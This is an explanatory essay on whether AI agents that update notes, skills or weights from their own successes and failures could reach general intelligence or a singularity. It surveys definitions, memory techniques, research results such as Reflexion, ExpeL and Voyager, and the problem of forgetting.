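# Would an AI system that learns from its own successes and failures approach general intelligence or a singularity?

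## What does the claim say, and what would count as general intelligence or a singularity?

Most AI systems in use today run on a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Developers usually freeze the weights before releasing the model, so it can work through a thousand problems without getting better at the next one. Some newer systems, called self-updating agents, record what worked and what failed, revise that record, and act on it next time. The claim is that such an agent, if it ran for long enough, would match or exceed human ability in general, and that each improvement would then speed up the next, leading to a singularity.

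A self-updating agent might book train tickets for a small office. A language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text, does its reading and writing. During a booking, the model can read the request, the timetable and the fares. This text is its context, which it loses when the task ends unless something saves it. One week the agent buys the cheapest ticket for a client meeting. The client moves the meeting, the ticket can't be refunded, and the office manager complains. The agent adds a line to a file saying that tickets for client meetings should allow changes. Before the next client meeting, it reads that line and buys a ticket that can be changed.

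The file is the agent's knowledge base. Here it holds notes in plain English, but a knowledge base can also consist of stored cases, skills written as code, or the weights if the builders let the agent retrain. The manager's complaint is feedback, and it is also an external check because it comes from outside the agent. If the agent had only reread and approved its own booking, the feedback would have been only as good as the agent's judgement. To find out whether the agent has learned anything beyond client meetings, the office would have to give it held-out tasks, which are tasks it never saw while learning, such as booking hotels or arranging a conference for two hundred people.

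A system can keep a record of its experiences without learning from them. *Continual Learning*, an essay on an AI researcher's blog, gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A perfect diary would give that robot a memory. But if it never worked out from the diary that the ferns dry out fastest, it would still lack what researchers call continual learning, which means improving through a sequence of experiences without losing what came before.

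### Three claims in one

The improvement claim is that a self-updating agent gets better at tasks like those it has already encountered. The generality claim is that this improvement continues until the agent matches or exceeds human ability in every domain. The acceleration claim is that the improvement then speeds itself up, leading to a singularity. Evidence for one of these claims usually isn't evidence for the next, though it is easily mistaken for it.

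An agent can keep improving indefinitely without approaching generality. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a very simple example of a table that stores every situation it has met with a suitable response, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. The table gets steadily better at any video game for which it can collect enough play. But how far it can generalize from stored situations to new ones depends on its rule for measuring nearness, which no amount of play changes. Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which learned a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 of its more than 100 characters, from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening the system to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

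A system could also have general intelligence without accelerating AI progress. Almost anyone would say that an educated adult has general intelligence, yet most educated adults cannot build a better AI system. For this reason, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches a well-educated adult, from "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. Even a machine that could do the research might find each advance harder than the last, in which case progress would continue without speeding up. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow that Recursive AI could arrive before AGI. A machine might, for example, be excellent at AI research but very poor at following a film.

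### What would count as general intelligence

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts the exchange and also criticises Marcus for helping to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, then arguing from a different and more demanding list of requirements. The choice of definition matters even more for a self-updating agent, because the leading definitions differ on whether filling a knowledge base makes an agent more intelligent.

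Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew on expert definitions of human intelligence and arrived at one phrase: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment, for them, is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward, a number that shows how well things are going. This is feedback in its barest form. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

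$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its intelligence. The sum runs over $E$, the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. No program can compute $K$ in general, so the formula can serve as a definition of intelligence but not as a usable test.

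It still allows some rankings. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. The learner takes the best-looking action nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. This is close to the smallest possible self-updating agent. It ranks higher because it learns a little in almost every environment, while Deep Blue only plays chess. But in a game that rewards the player only for switching between two moves, the crude learner never learns to alternate, however long it plays, because its table does not record its own previous move. It can learn to alternate if the table goes one step further back.

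Legg and Hutter's formula treats an agent as a rule that turns its whole history into its next action, so the agent's score already accounts for all the learning it will ever do. The ticket agent's score therefore doesn't rise when it adds lines to its file, and the generality claim becomes a claim about how good its way of learning is. Legg and Hutter seem content with this, because in their view coping with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience and not of intelligence.

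Chollet makes the same separation more sharply. Skill, he argues, is something a developer can buy, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice, and neither purchase shows that the system can handle anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the weights that he attaches to different tasks, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

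and the score is an average over some chosen range of tasks. Priors are the relevant information in the system at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how much of a good solution is still missing from the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. It is zero when whatever worked in the past goes on working.

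One of his examples bears on what a knowledge base should keep. A learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it mislabels a third point, −0.1, which is "true". A learner that had kept both raw points and used the label of the nearer one would have been right. An agent that reduces its successes to the shortest lesson may discard information it needs later.

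Chollet's formal learner is recognisably a self-updating agent, with a state and a function that produces a new state from the latest situation, response and feedback. To measure what it has learned, he freezes the program it has produced and runs it on new situations. For simplicity he wipes the learner's state between tasks, though he notes that the scheme extends to lifelong learning. If the state carries over, everything relevant that the agent stored on earlier tasks counts as priors for the next one, and so goes into the denominator. Ten thousand remembered bookings make the ticket agent more skilful without making it more intelligent. To become more intelligent, it would have to master something unfamiliar with less help and less practice than before.

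He also argues that general intelligence is a matter of degree over some range of tasks, not something a system either has or lacks. The human range is narrower than it feels to us. People pack shapes well in two dimensions, worse in three, and not at all in four. On this view, matching humans "across the board" has to mean matching them across the range of human tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". To make this measurable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Ten abilities each count for 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing, and speed. They deliberately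 leave out physical skills.

OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored 0% on long-term memory storage, a deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues call "amnesia". The memory tests use everyday tasks, such as recalling the ending of a draft the user shared the day before or applying a formatting standard mentioned earlier in the week. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, which is working out an unstated rule from repeated right-or-wrong feedback. Adaptation counts for only one point in a hundred, though it is nearly all of what a self-updating agent does.

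These scores date from 2025. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still led with the same two models, so we can infer little from the scores about Astra or its contemporaries. It is also unclear how to score a model with a knowledge base attached. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long contexts and search through stored documents as workarounds that hide the gap, and suggest that a real long-term memory might keep adjusting the weights. But they specify their tests as tasks, and a model with a good file of notes should pass several of them. Their definition does not quite settle whether the ticket agent, which remembers what the manager said last month, has memory storage or only imitates it.

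The equal weights are also open to challenge. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could be generally intelligent, however many points it scored elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They say that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would be functionally impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total. Legg and Hutter had earlier objected to a proposal to test machines with human intelligence tests, because such tests rely on the assumption that the person taking them is not a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering test questions, and a computer might be. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this problem by describing tasks instead of using fixed question sets, which helps but cannot rule it out.

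*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, notes that test-based definitions leave out autonomous agency and do not state whether good answers to prompts are enough. A system could therefore get a perfect score and qualify as AGI without ever setting itself a task or revising its own knowledge afterwards.

### What would count as a singularity

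The popular sense of "singularity" comes largely from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, meant the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled John von Neumann talking of an approaching singularity in human affairs, but von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, while Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Vinge took the mechanism from I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design better machines. In this loose sense, a singularity is a limit on forecasting and does not require growth to follow a particular curve.

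In the strict sense, a quantity $x$ has a singularity at a finite time $T$ if $x(t)$ grows without limit as $t$ approaches $T$. A capability that doubles every year becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any given date, so it has no singularity. Now suppose that the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The waiting times add up to two years, so an unlimited number of doublings fits inside that period. Vinge's phrase "exponential runaway" describes the yearly doubling, which is not a singularity in the strict sense, although elsewhere he describes each generation of machines producing the next on a shorter time scale, which is closer. No real capability becomes infinite, so an equation with a strict singularity must fail at some time before $T$.

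So progress could get much faster without reaching either kind of singularity. Vinge calls a mind like ours running a million times faster only "weakly" superhuman, and he doubts that a dog's mind, run at great speed through a thousand years of experience, would arrive at a single human insight. A system that learns from experience may therefore lack something that more experience would not provide.

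### Competence and consciousness

All three definitions of general intelligence concern what a system can do or learn to do, and none mentions consciousness, that is, whether the system experiences anything. Vinge combines intelligence and consciousness when he writes of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, but his argument depends only on intelligence. It would apply equally to an unconscious machine that designed better machines.

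The confusion is more harmful in objections. Vinge lists John Searle's argument against machine minds among the reasons the singularity might never happen. Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word, and concluded that a computer could also give all the right answers and understand nothing. Even if he was right, the answers would still be correct. If the questions were about how to build a better computer, the room would supply good designs, so Searle's argument doesn't count against the acceleration claim.

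Legg and Hutter reply to Searle that understanding, consciousness and emotion matter to their definition only so far as they measurably affect performance, which they say is not the same as denying that such things exist. They would also count Ned Block's imaginary machine, which passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, as intelligent if it worked across a wide range of environments. Under Chollet's definition, the machine would score next to nothing, because its table contains all the answers from the beginning and it acquires no skill. A definition of intelligence can therefore depend on how a system gets its answers without bringing in consciousness.

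Consciousness may still matter for general intelligence. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that various theories of what consciousness is for tie it to specific cognitive abilities. If those theories are correct, a system without the relevant functions might be worse at learning new things. That argument is about competence, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. Anyone who holds that a self-updating agent cannot reach general intelligence because it lacks consciousness has to explain what consciousness does for performance and why nothing else could do it.

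## How does an AI system update its own knowledge from successes and failures?

The updating is ordinary computation, as one mistake can show. Suppose the office's ticket agent also books hotels. It enters a guest's arrival date, 25 April 2027, as 04/25/2027 in a form that requires the day first. The form rejects the date because there is no month 25.

### The update loop

In trying to make the booking, the agent leaves a trajectory, which is a step-by-step record of what it saw and did. Something then has to judge the outcome. Here the form does, which makes it an external check, though a patchy one. For a guest arriving on 5 April, the agent would have entered 04/05/2027, the form would have booked 4 May, and the agent would have recorded a success. There are 132 such dates in a year, against 221 that produce an error. (On the remaining 12, such as 4 April, the day and the month are the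 same number.)

After a failure, the agent has to work out which of its steps caused it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. An error message beside the date field makes this easy. If the site had only reported that the booking failed, the agent might have blamed the guest's card. The agent then writes a lesson, which must not be too general. "Always put the day first" will cause trouble on American sites, so the agent should write "this site takes the day first." Before the next booking, it has to find the lesson among everything else it has stored and put it where it can affect what the model does.

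Write $\theta_t$ for the weights before task number $t$, and $M_t$ for the rest of the knowledge base. Given a task $x_t$, the agent retrieves some part of its store, $R(M_t,x_t)$, and acts on it, which produces a trajectory $\tau_t$ and feedback $f_t$. An update rule $U$ then proposes new weights and a new store:

$$(\tilde\theta_{t+1},\tilde M_{t+1})=U(\theta_t,M_t,\tau_t,f_t)$$

This simplifies the notation in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write software. The tildes mark a proposal, which the system can accept or discard. The survey's notation also has a term for the harness, the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools, because some agents rewrite that too. Many systems don't change the weights, so $\tilde\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t$ and all the learning happens in $M$. In a broader survey of reasoning agents, Liu, Wei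 and colleagues (2026) draw their main technical division between methods that freeze the weights and methods that train them.

Zhou and colleagues are strict about what counts as improvement. If the agent tries again with 25/04/2027 and gets the room, that shows the date was right. Whether the lesson was right depends on later bookings. They therefore compare the updated agent with the same agent before the update, on the same tasks and with the same budget:

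$$\Delta J_t=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[s(A_{t+1},q)-s(A_t,q)\big]$$

Here $A_t$ is the whole agent before the update, $A_{t+1}$ is the agent after it, $s$ is the score on a task $q$, and the average is taken over the tasks the lesson is supposed to help with. An agent can store a lesson, retrieve it and behave differently because of it even when $\Delta J_t$ is zero or negative.

### Context and written notes

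The easiest place to keep the date lesson is the context, which already contains the error message. The model reads the message and enters the date the other way round. Language models can pick up a pattern from text in their context with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. The context can hold a lot of text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on memory in AI systems, equates a context of 128,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) with a 300-page book. But the model loses the lesson when the session ends.

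In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent write down lessons from each attempt to use in the next. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model uses both the attempt and the score to write a short explanation of what went wrong, which the actor sees on its next attempt. The agent usually kept only its last one to three explanations, because contexts were short at the time. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the evaluator could be a crude rule that counted an attempt as having gone wrong if the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times running, or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that started afresh each time stopped improving after six or seven rounds. Both agents repeated the same tasks, so the experiment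 measured how well they corrected their mistakes, not whether the corrections helped on other tasks.

Shinn and colleagues also tested whether writing the explanation helped the agent more than just rereading its last attempt. On questions about Wikipedia articles, adding the explanation improved the agent's score by 8 percentage points over rereading alone.

In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an agent that keeps lessons across tasks. It practises on a set of training tasks, retrying its failures as Reflexion does, and saves every attempt. A language model then compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task and edits a list of general rules by adding a rule, rewording one, or voting one up or down. The date rule would start with an importance count of two, gain a point whenever another comparison supported it, and lose a point whenever one contradicted it.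 The agent deletes any rule whose count reaches zero. It also keeps its successful attempts whole and looks up the most similar ones to use as examples for a new task.

The rules helped more with the Wikipedia questions, of which the agent answered 36% correctly with rules alone and 31% with stored attempts alone. In ALFWorld, where success depends on getting a particular sequence of actions right, stored attempts did better, by 55% to 50%. Using both raised the agent's score from 28% to 39% on the Wikipedia questions and from 40% to 59% in ALFWorld, compared with using neither. When Zhao and colleagues supplied random past successes in ALFWorld instead of similar ones, the score fell from 59% to 42.5%, barely above the 40% it reached with no memory.

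Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the rule-writing model the agent's explanations of its failures along with its attempts. The score on the Wikipedia questions fell from 39% to 29%. They suspect that the agent invented some of the explanations. An agent's explanation of why it failed is a guess, and turning that guess into a general rule can hurt performance on unrelated tasks.

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) dropped the separate practice phase and ran the loop on a continuous stream of tasks, with no answer key. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded. The agent then extracts strategies from its successes and warnings about pitfalls from its failures, and stores each lesson with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. For a new task, it retrieves the lessons whose embeddings are closest to the task's. Embeddings are lists of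 numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 48.8% of the time with this memory and 40.5% without it, and needed fewer steps with it.

Ouyang and colleagues improved the result further, to 51.8%, by having the agent make five attempts at each task and compare them before writing anything down. The comparison helps with credit assignment. If three attempts to book the hotel fail and two succeed, and the successful ones differ from the failures only in the date format, the agent has much less reason to blame the card.

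The judge remains a weak point. If the judging model sees a confirmation page for 4 May, it may well label the booking a success, and the agent will then store the wrong date format as a validated strategy. Zhou and colleagues describe studies in which similar errors occurred. In one, agents overrated failed attempts and kept retrieving them as good examples. Correcting the ratings raised accuracy on a database task from 54.0% to 56.9%. In another, 15 of 60 runs produced permanent new rules based on failures that had never occurred.

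Updating the notes can also make an agent perform worse. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had a language model rewrite its entire memory after every task. By step 60 the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

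Their own system, ACE, updates individual entries in its memory and never rewrites the whole. One component attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into short entries, which ordinary code merges into the existing list. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, for how often the agent has found it helpful and how often harmful. After a few American bookings, the entry "always put the day first" would have a high harmful count, and the agent could correct it without touching the others. The system periodically removes near-duplicates.

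Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with concise ones, because they can pick out the relevant parts themselves. This fits Chollet's example of the learner that did worse because it kept only the shortest rule. But keeping more information doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues mention CTIM-Rover, a coding agent with memories from earlier tasks that did no better than the version without them, probably because irrelevant memories distracted it.

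### Skills saved as code

A written note only works if the model reads it and follows it correctly every time. For something as mechanical as a date format, the agent could write a small function instead:

```
def form_date(date, day_first):
    return date.strftime("%d/%m/%Y" if day_first else "%m/%d/%Y")
```

The agent still has to know which kind of form it is facing, but once it does, the function can't get the order wrong.

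*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft in this way. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposes a task suited to what the agent can already do, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program to carry it out. The game reports what is missing (two more planks, for example), and the programming language reports any errors in the code. GPT-4 revises the program accordingly. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the agent has completed the task. If it has, the agent saves the program in a skill library, indexed by an embedding of its description. If four rounds of revision don't produce a working program, the agent moves on to another task. For each new task, it retrieves the five most relevant skills from the library. New programs can call these skills, so a program for making a pickaxe can use an older one for making sticks.

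Voyager got stone tools, an early goal, about as quickly without the library as with it. For iron tools, it needed an average of 21 rounds with the library and 29 without it. It got diamond tools in one of three runs with the library and in none without it. Three runs are too few to settle much, but this pattern is what one would expect if skills help mainly when later skills build on them. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which had failed all four new tasks on its own. After Wang and colleagues gave it the library, AutoGPT completed three of the four at least once.

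### Weights

To put the date lesson into the weights, a developer needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called a loss. For language models the usual loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. If the model gives "25/04/2027" a probability of 0.2, the loss is $-\ln 0.2\approx 1.61$. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. The gradient, $\nabla L$, is a list with one number per weight, which tells how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

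$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. After enough steps on enough examples, the model puts the day first on such forms without any reminder.

This requires a correct answer to learn from, but often the only feedback is that one attempt worked and another did not. An agent can still train on the pair by making the successful attempt more probable relative to the failed one. Zhou and colleagues describe Agent-RLVR, which does this for software repair. It uses tests to find failed attempts, gives the model guidance and lets it retry, then trains it on the resulting pairs of successes and failures. The share of problems the model solved on a standard software repair benchmark rose from 9.4% to 22.4%.

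Changing the weights can cause problems because they also handle everything else the model does. A note about hotel forms sits on its own line of a file, but a gradient step that improves the model on hotel forms also slightly changes how it handles train timetables and French verbs. If the agent trains for a month only on day-first forms, it may forget how to fill in American, month-first ones. Such a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on a new one is called catastrophic forgetting. Some of the old knowledge may remain. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, cites studies in which most of the damage was in a network's final layers, and retraining those layers restored much of the old skill.

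Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, in which earlier learning makes a network worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of image tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. The later tasks were no harder than the earlier ones, but networks trained with standard methods eventually did about as badly on them as a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers.

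### Remedies for forgetting and loss of plasticity

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, define the goal of continual learning as keeping the total loss low over all tasks so far:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{k=1}^{T} L_k(\theta)$$

where $L_k$ is the average loss on task $k$. An agent that trains only on its latest experience is minimising the last term and ignoring the rest. Replay puts the others back, at least approximately, by mixing stored examples of old tasks into the new training data. It is the most direct remedy, but someone has to store the old examples, which may be private.

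Elastic weight consolidation does without them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, added a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the old task:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^{*}_i)^2$$

Here $\theta^{*}_i$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the network's old predictions are to that weight, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. Each weight behaves as if a spring were pulling it back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to the old task. With $\lambda=1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss if $F_i$ is 10 but only 0.0005 if $F_i$ is 0.1, so the network does most of its new learning in weights that the old task hardly used. The method allowed a single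 network to learn several Atari games one after another, though it played them less well than separate networks trained on each game.

A third approach freezes the original weights and adds a new module for each task. Chen and colleagues say this could nearly eliminate forgetting, but the modules accumulate, and keeping tasks separate limits how much learning one can improve performance on another.

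To address loss of plasticity, which none of these methods targets, Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation. This is ordinary training, except that the algorithm also keeps a running estimate of how much each unit in the network contributes and occasionally resets a very small fraction of the least useful units to new random values. In their experiments, networks trained this way kept learning new tasks where standard networks had stalled.

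Much of this research used small networks, and the problems may be milder in large ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Larger models forget less, partly because gradients for different tasks overlap less when spread over more weights. Earlier training on a wide range of data reduces forgetting further. Common training techniques also reduce loss of plasticity. The essay concludes that scale has greatly reduced interference but has not eliminated it.

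Two lines of work from 2025 try to make weight updates part of a language model's normal operation. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger and colleagues had a model write out implications of a new passage, then trained the model on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing material that improved its later answers. The model then answered 47.0% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. However, its performance on earlier passages declined as the updates accumulated.

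Nested Learning, an approach from Google researchers, is based on the observation that a standard language model learns at only two speeds: its context changes with every token, and its weights never change in use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how the researchers' design, Hope, adds intermediate speeds through a chain of blocks whose weights update at different rates, so that what the fast blocks learn can gradually reach the slower ones. In one test, a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost the first language once the second was introduced. A version with three update speeds did almost as well as when it learned only one language. The models tested were fairly small, the largest with about 8 billion weights, and the essay leaves open whether the method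 will scale.

### The stores compared

| Store | Cost | Capacity | Removing a bad lesson | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Nothing to write, but the model must process it | One session's worth of text | End the session | Anyone can read it |
| Written notes | A few model calls to write, then extra text on every use | Almost unlimited on disk; only what the agent retrieves has any effect | Delete the entry | Anyone can read them |
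| Skills as code | Writing and testing, then cheap to run | As for notes, and skills can call other skills | Delete or revert the function, after checking what depends on it | A programmer can read and test them |
| Weights | A training run, then no extra text | Very large, but shared by every task | Restore an earlier copy and lose everything learned since | Mostly by testing behaviour |

A 50-token note that the model reads before each of 10,000 bookings adds half a million tokens to process, while a lesson trained into the weights adds none. This favours storing lessons that apply to nearly everything in the weights and lessons about one hotel's website in notes. But a model with different weights for each customer is expensive to run, because providers keep costs down by passing many customers' requests through the same weights at once.

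Notes and skills are also harder to undo than the table suggests. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which removing harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because the agent had since written new skills that inherited their errors. In another study, an agent copied a malicious skill into skills it wrote, and the copies remained after the original was gone.

Commercial products have so far relied mainly on notes and skills. Zhou and colleagues surveyed coding agents as of September 2026 and found that most keep written memory between sessions, including Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Several also save procedures for reuse, and a few let users or agents change the harness. None is publicly documented as updating its weights from a customer's own projects. Developers train new models on pooled data and on their own release schedules, so a user's correction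 doesn't immediately change the weights. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work similarly, adding a summary of past conversations to the context of each new one.

The products differ mainly in how they accept updates. Google's Gemini CLI drafts memories and skills but does not use them until the user approves. Claude Code writes notes without asking, in files that the user can edit. Copilot attaches a source to each fact it stores about a project, checks the fact against the current code before relying on it, and drops facts it hasn't used. No comparable check exists for updates to a model's weights. A successful repair doesn't show which weights should have changed, and a bad update could affect unrelated tasks or, if customers share the model, leak one customer's code to another.

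## Why might such a system be expected to reach general intelligence?

An agent that writes notes, saves skills or retrains its weights can go on adding to its knowledge base for as long as someone pays for the computing. The argument for the generality claim is that this process has no natural stopping point short of human ability. It has four premises:

1. A machine can learn every human ability from feedback.
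2. On balance, each update makes the agent better.
3. The improvement doesn't level off below human ability in any domain.
4. The agent can get enough usable experience to learn what it needs.

If all four are true, the agent will eventually match people in every area, though this could take a very long time. The best reason to think that human abilities are learnable is that people learn them. Nobody is born knowing how to book a train or prove a theorem. But people are born with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and a machine would need some substitute for that head start. Whether updates help on balance depends on the system. The agent whose memory collapsed to 122 tokens did worse than it had with no memory.

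### From Turing's child machine to the "era of experience"

In a 1947 lecture, quoted in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Alan Turing said that letting a machine alter its own instructions would provide a mechanism for learning, "but this of course does not get us very far". He went further in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), suggesting that programmers simulate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of simulating an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The machine would tend to repeat what had led up to a reward and avoid what had come just before a punishment. Turing taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching methods were too unorthodox to consider the experiment a success.

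Turing also saw that learning from rewards and punishments alone is slow. Each one is a yes or a no and carries at most one bit of information, so a pupil needs about ten to pick the right rule out of 1,000 equally likely candidates, even if it asks perfect questions. Turing wrote that a child who had to discover the text of a poem this way would end up very sore. He therefore wanted the machine to understand instructions as well. The office manager can instruct the ticket agent in this way, by explaining a mistake to it in one sentence.

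Turing's machine still needs a teacher. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in 2001 that an AI system can maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find and correct its mistakes, and the system can't grow beyond what those people can keep track of. The ticket agent can verify its prediction that a form will accept a date by submitting the form. It doesn't need a person's help, but it relies on the form's response rather than its own opinion.

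In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) defined a generally intelligent system mainly by its ability to learn. Such a system can acquire almost any knowledge or skill, however little it starts with. Voss wrote that only processing and storage capacity would limit what a well-designed system could learn, and he cited people as evidence: "human intelligence is the proof!" People do prove that a general learner is possible, but not that any particular design is one. Voss also believed that the computers of 2002 were already adequate, given the right design, but that belief has not led to such a machine.

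In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that a single goal could produce many abilities if the environment was rich enough. A squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. An agent that learned to maximise reward in a complex world might likewise acquire perception, memory, language and social skills without anyone building them in separately. Silver and colleagues offered no guarantee about how much experience this would take, so their hypothesis supports the premise that abilities can be learned but leaves open whether an agent could get enough experience to learn them.

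In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn from long streams of interaction, with rewards based on measurable consequences. An agent asked to improve a user's fitness, for instance, would learn from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Part of the motive is that human writing is running out. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data …*, the research group Epoch AI projects that developers will have used all public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, sometime between 2026 and 2032. An agent that acts in the world produces new data every day, though it may not be able to learn much from that data.

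### Checkers and chess

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, is the earliest well-known precedent. It scored a position with a weighted sum of features, such as its advantage in pieces. By looking several moves ahead, it got a better estimate of the position's value than the formula alone gave, and it adjusted the weights to bring the formula's score closer to that estimate. Samuel reported that after eight to ten hours of play, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

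The program could also get worse. It was comparing its own estimates with each other, and a scoring formula can be consistent without predicting wins well. Sutton and Andrew Barto suggest in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that this may explain why Samuel's program sometimes deteriorated during long periods of self-play. Samuel got it improving again by setting its largest weight to zero.

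AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, learned from the results of its games. For any position, its neural network produces a probability $p$ for each possible move and a prediction $v$ of the final result. A search program uses these to explore possible continuations, and concentrates on the promising ones. How often it tries each move gives a new and usually better set of probabilities, $\pi$. When the game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the network to reduce

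$$(z-v)^2-\pi\cdot\ln p$$

plus a small term that discourages large weights. Reducing the first part brings the prediction closer to what happened. Reducing the second teaches the network to favour straight away the moves that it had needed a search to find. The next search then starts from a better network and can find better moves still.

All four premises can hold in a closed game such as chess. AlphaZero started with random play and learned without human games. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

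AlphaZero succeeded largely because it had the rules of the game, which it could use to work out exactly what each imagined move would lead to and who had won at the end. It played against a copy of itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was. It played 44 million games of chess in training, and losing one had no consequence beyond the electricity used. The ticket agent has no such rules for working out how a client will react to a six o'clock train. A complaint may come a month later or never, and the agent can't book travel to the same meeting a thousand times to see which ticket works best.

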